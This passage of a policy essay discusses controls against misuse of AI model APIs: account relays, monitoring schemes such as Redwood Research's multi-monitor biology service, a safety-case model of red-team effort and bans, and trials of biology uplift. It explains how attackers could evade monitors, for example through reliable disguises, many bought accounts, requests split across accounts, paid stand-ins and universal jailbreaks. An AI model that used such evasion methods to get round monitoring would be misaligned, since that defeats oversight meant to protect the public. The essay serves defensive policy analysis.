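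The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, since Uren considers action against specific companies more promising than dismantling the whole market. The laboratories are few, and they need long-term relationships with suppliers, investors and customers. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, so it has something to lose. A relay run by an unidentified person from a Beijing office has no such exposure, and it can survive on business from students and programmers even if every laboratory stops buying.

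Sanctions on the laboratories would therefore be a reasonable way to reduce distillation, but they would do little to stop unauthorised resale. They could also hurt American businesses that use Chinese models. War on the Rocks quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models when those are cheaper than American ones.

American pressure may also make Chinese authorities less willing to act against relays. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the April memo as part of a coordinated effort by the US government and industry, driven by unease about China's progress. Officials who share that view have little reason to ask WeChat and Alipay to cut off relays on behalf of American companies.

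The United States has more control over advanced chips, which a laboratory needs to train a model on the answers it collects. IAPS wanted the government to address the link between distillation and chip access, and The Information reports that the Commerce Department introduced a stricter chip rule in November. Chip limits affect Chinese developers whether or not they have used fraudulent accounts. The limits could also help the relays, because if Chinese models fall further behind, more people in China will want to buy access to American ones.

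## Can account controls prevent rare, severe misuse?

Account controls can make it harder to get help with a mass-casualty weapon from a model API, but they can't prevent it by themselves. Bans and identity checks slow down people seeking this help and may expose them. But a single account may be enough to collect the answers, so these controls protect the public only if the model and its filters also block most dangerous requests.

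### When one failure is too many

Banks can tolerate some fraud and learn from the cases they miss. Card fraud in Britain still costs hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and people keep using their cards.

Refunds can repair the harm from card fraud, but not from an attack that kills a million people. Suppose a company's controls cut the chance of such an attack from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent. That is a much larger proportional reduction than British banks achieve against card fraud, but the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths a year. The company also can't improve its controls by studying earlier failures. Developers have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the capabilities they fear, which Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

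Raising an abuser's costs is less effective too. A relay closes when its accounts cost more than its customers pay, but someone who wants to kill strangers has no revenue to lose. They stop only if they run out of money, time, skill or patience.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might require keeping hacking requests below about 100,000. In biology, a few hundred requests could be too many. The hacking estimate dates from the time of GPT-4 and assumes that AI mainly makes human hackers cheaper. Anthropic has since described individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, so the tolerable number of hacking requests is probably lower now.

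### Reasons for more optimism than spam suggests

A spammer writes the message, and the email provider only decides whether to deliver it. In API abuse, the AI company's model has to write the harmful answer, and the company can use software to screen the request first. A refusal therefore withholds something the abuser needs. Even if the model answers, building a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of further work, which gives investigators time to act.

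The dangerous knowledge is also concentrated in a few fields, such as virology, so a company can restrict it to vetted users without inconveniencing most customers.

Very few people want to cause mass death, and many of them probably have no contacts among criminal account sellers. They may not need them, because relays advertise openly and serve students. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in all five of Anthropic's published biology cases "circumvented controls" on regional access. But none of those cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may have kept such users away, or Anthropic may have missed some.

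### One catch in a hundred requests

Redwood Research's proposal relies on the assumption that a weapon-maker would need at least hundreds of answers. The argument is that the groups of most concern are small and lack top experts, so they would get stuck repeatedly and need the equivalent of many hours of advice.

The company would remove sensitive biology from its general model's training data, then train a second model on that biology and offer it through a separate API. Customers would have to show a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which would discourage casual use and help fund the monitoring. Several different models would monitor the traffic, and biologists would review the most suspicious requests. The company would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking help with a weapon and refer them to the FBI.

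No single monitor has to be very good. Suppose reviewers can examine only one request in 1,000, and the monitors flag a skilled attacker's request for review 5 percent of the time. The attacker's chance of getting *n* requests past the monitors is 0.95 to the power of *n*.

| Dangerous requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

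If ten answers were enough, the monitors would have to catch each request about 40 percent of the time to have a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few brilliant answers might be enough, but considers this less likely.

The calculation also treats each request as a new, independent chance to catch the attacker. If one attacker in ten had a disguise that always worked, monitors could catch at most 90 percent of attackers, however many requests each attacker sent. Redwood Research proposes making such a disguise harder to find by giving monitors different inputs. For example, some would get only the question, some only the answer, and some a randomly paraphrased version.

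An attacker would also get few chances to practise, since the company would ban anyone it caught trying. The market for accounts matters most here, because someone who can buy fifty accounts can lose forty-nine of them while looking for a disguise that works. The passport check is meant to prevent this, but paid stand-ins weaken it. A check of the customer's institution, which some companies already use for their most capable models, would be harder to pass fifty times.

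Even a 99.4 percent catch rate might not be enough if many people tried. With 200 attackers, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one got through. Redwood Research's answer is a rule requiring the company to shut down the biology service or greatly strengthen its monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempted weapon-making with its models. The rule is sensible, but it would take effect too late if one of the first few attackers succeeded.

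Anthropic's current arrangement is similar but relies more on its safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach knowledge that Redwood Research's general model would not have. But removing that knowledge would give ordinary users poor answers to many innocent biology questions. Neither arrangement addresses open-weight models.

### Checking permission when it matters

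Shah and colleagues describe Redwood Research's separate service and another option, in which everyone uses the full model but a request for a dangerous capability triggers a permission check. This second option would let more people use the full model for ordinary work. A prompt that tricks the model into answering would not be enough, because the check is separate from the model. However, the check can work only if the company's software recognises the request as dangerous.

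The review would resemble a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) process. The company would check the customer's identity and intended use, then monitor for activity that didn't match them. It could also consult lists of known terrorists and examine the customer's past requests.

Shah and colleagues also draw a lesson from American banks, which must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers began splitting larger sums across days and accounts, so lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. An AI company could likewise ban customers for evading its monitoring, even if it could not prove what they intended to do.

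A harmful task can also be split across requests and accounts that each look harmless, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) show in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Monitoring therefore has to compare accounts as well as judge each one. That gets harder as ordinary traffic grows, which is another reason to keep the most sensitive biology in a small service where reviewers know who the customers are.

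Shah and colleagues describe access control in AI as "still an emerging area". They say tests can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but turning these results into an estimate of overall risk requires more research.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to make that estimate. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary AI company worried about misuse by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

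The company first measures how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent the work a novice would need help with. A **red team**, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered. Each tester's results form a curve relating hours spent to requests answered.

Constant bans would interrupt this test, so the company measures their effect separately. When a tester does something that would normally get them banned, the company lets them keep the account but adds time to their total. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the KYC checks.

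The company then uses these results to estimate risk. Experts judge how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both without AI and with an unprotected model. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days. The novice still reaches the same chance of success, but later:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

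Many novices will have given up by then. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, the yearly risk is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The company subtracts the risk that would exist without its model, and what remains is the risk the model adds.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten novices a year each need 600 answers, which takes 60 days at ten answers a day. Anyone who gets them all has a 1 percent chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has none. Getting past the filters adds 60 days. The company also bans each novice 30 times, and each new account takes two days to arrange, so the bans add another 60 days.

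| Invented example | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Filters and bans | 180 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Filters only | 120 | 12% | 0.012 |

If novices without AI would succeed 0.001 times a year, the unprotected model adds 0.039 successes and the fully protected one adds 0.004. The bans account for a substantial part of the reduction, but only because each one delays the novice by two days.

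Clymer and colleagues propose that the company keep testing after release, because outsiders may discover new ways past the safeguards. If the estimated risk is set to exceed an agreed threshold, the company would have one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, someone publishes a **universal jailbreak**, a method that makes the model answer almost any request. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to use the answers. One month is enough time to respond in that example, but it would not be if a novice could do the damage within days.

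### What bought accounts do to the argument

A novice who uses a relay avoids the delay that bans cause. This moves the example from the second row of the table to the third and more than doubles the expected number of successes. The access is also affordable, since 600 short exchanges cost about $29 at Fable's list price. A budget of $30,000 would pay for 1,000 stand-ins at $30 each.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A banned user can save some of that time by buying another account, so the company has to include the account market when it measures how long a ban delays someone. Its testers can't legally use stolen accounts or forged documents, and Clymer and colleagues propose that experts adjust for this. Test purchases like those in the Twitter study would give the experts firmer evidence for that adjustment.

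Another assumption is that a novice benefits from only a limited number of answers a day. The imaginary company updates its defences every 24 hours, so someone who finds a weakness can get only a few answers before the company fixes it. But a novice with many accounts might collect hundreds of answers on the first day and read them later. That would make the updates much less useful, even if the novice's laboratory work went no faster.

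The model also assumes that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They might instead use the protected AI model for harmless parts of the work and take the rest to another company's model. The red team's curve would then overstate how much the safeguards delay them.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a company can choose values that make the estimate err on the side of caution. However, a company that is too cautious may keep raising false alarms and restrict useful products for no benefit. They also say such a case is hard to make where a few requests could cause great harm or where there are many different routes to it, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

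The method is still useful for comparing controls. In the example, halving the time needed to replace an account would save the novice 30 days.

### How much do models help a novice?

Any such estimate depends on how much the model would help without safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models with their safety classifiers switched off.

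Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be chance. More participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

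The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Models did much better on written questions and computer-based tasks. Before the trial, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work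 requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing.

Bad advice was probably another reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 (21 percent) finished the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so as many as 41 percent of those with a workable plan finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

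In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that attackers' inexperience offers little protection anyway, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But very few completed the whole sequence, and the novices had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would need to find or build.

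Newer models may also do more of the work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulation leaves out the physical work at which many novices failed, but it covers planning and design, where the 2025 models often failed. Active Site, the group that ran the original trial, expects data from a new 2026 study of novices, according to MATS's *Active Site*.

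If a future trial found a larger effect, the danger would not rise in proportion. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in such a trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, but a company using Clymer and colleagues' model would have to rely on similar judgements.

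### Trained scientists behind the accounts

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the people in Anthropic's biology cases as scientists with institutional or state support, who already had much of the practical skill that the trial's participants lacked. They might need far fewer answers, which would weaken both Redwood Research's calculation and any safety case built around novices.

Their hidden identities do not show that they wanted a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted by Gounder, says the secrecy could indicate secret military work, or just scientists trying to reach the best tools for their research. Another expert told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks. If so, the blocks make dangerous users harder to find by pushing ordinary scientists to use relays and false accounts too.
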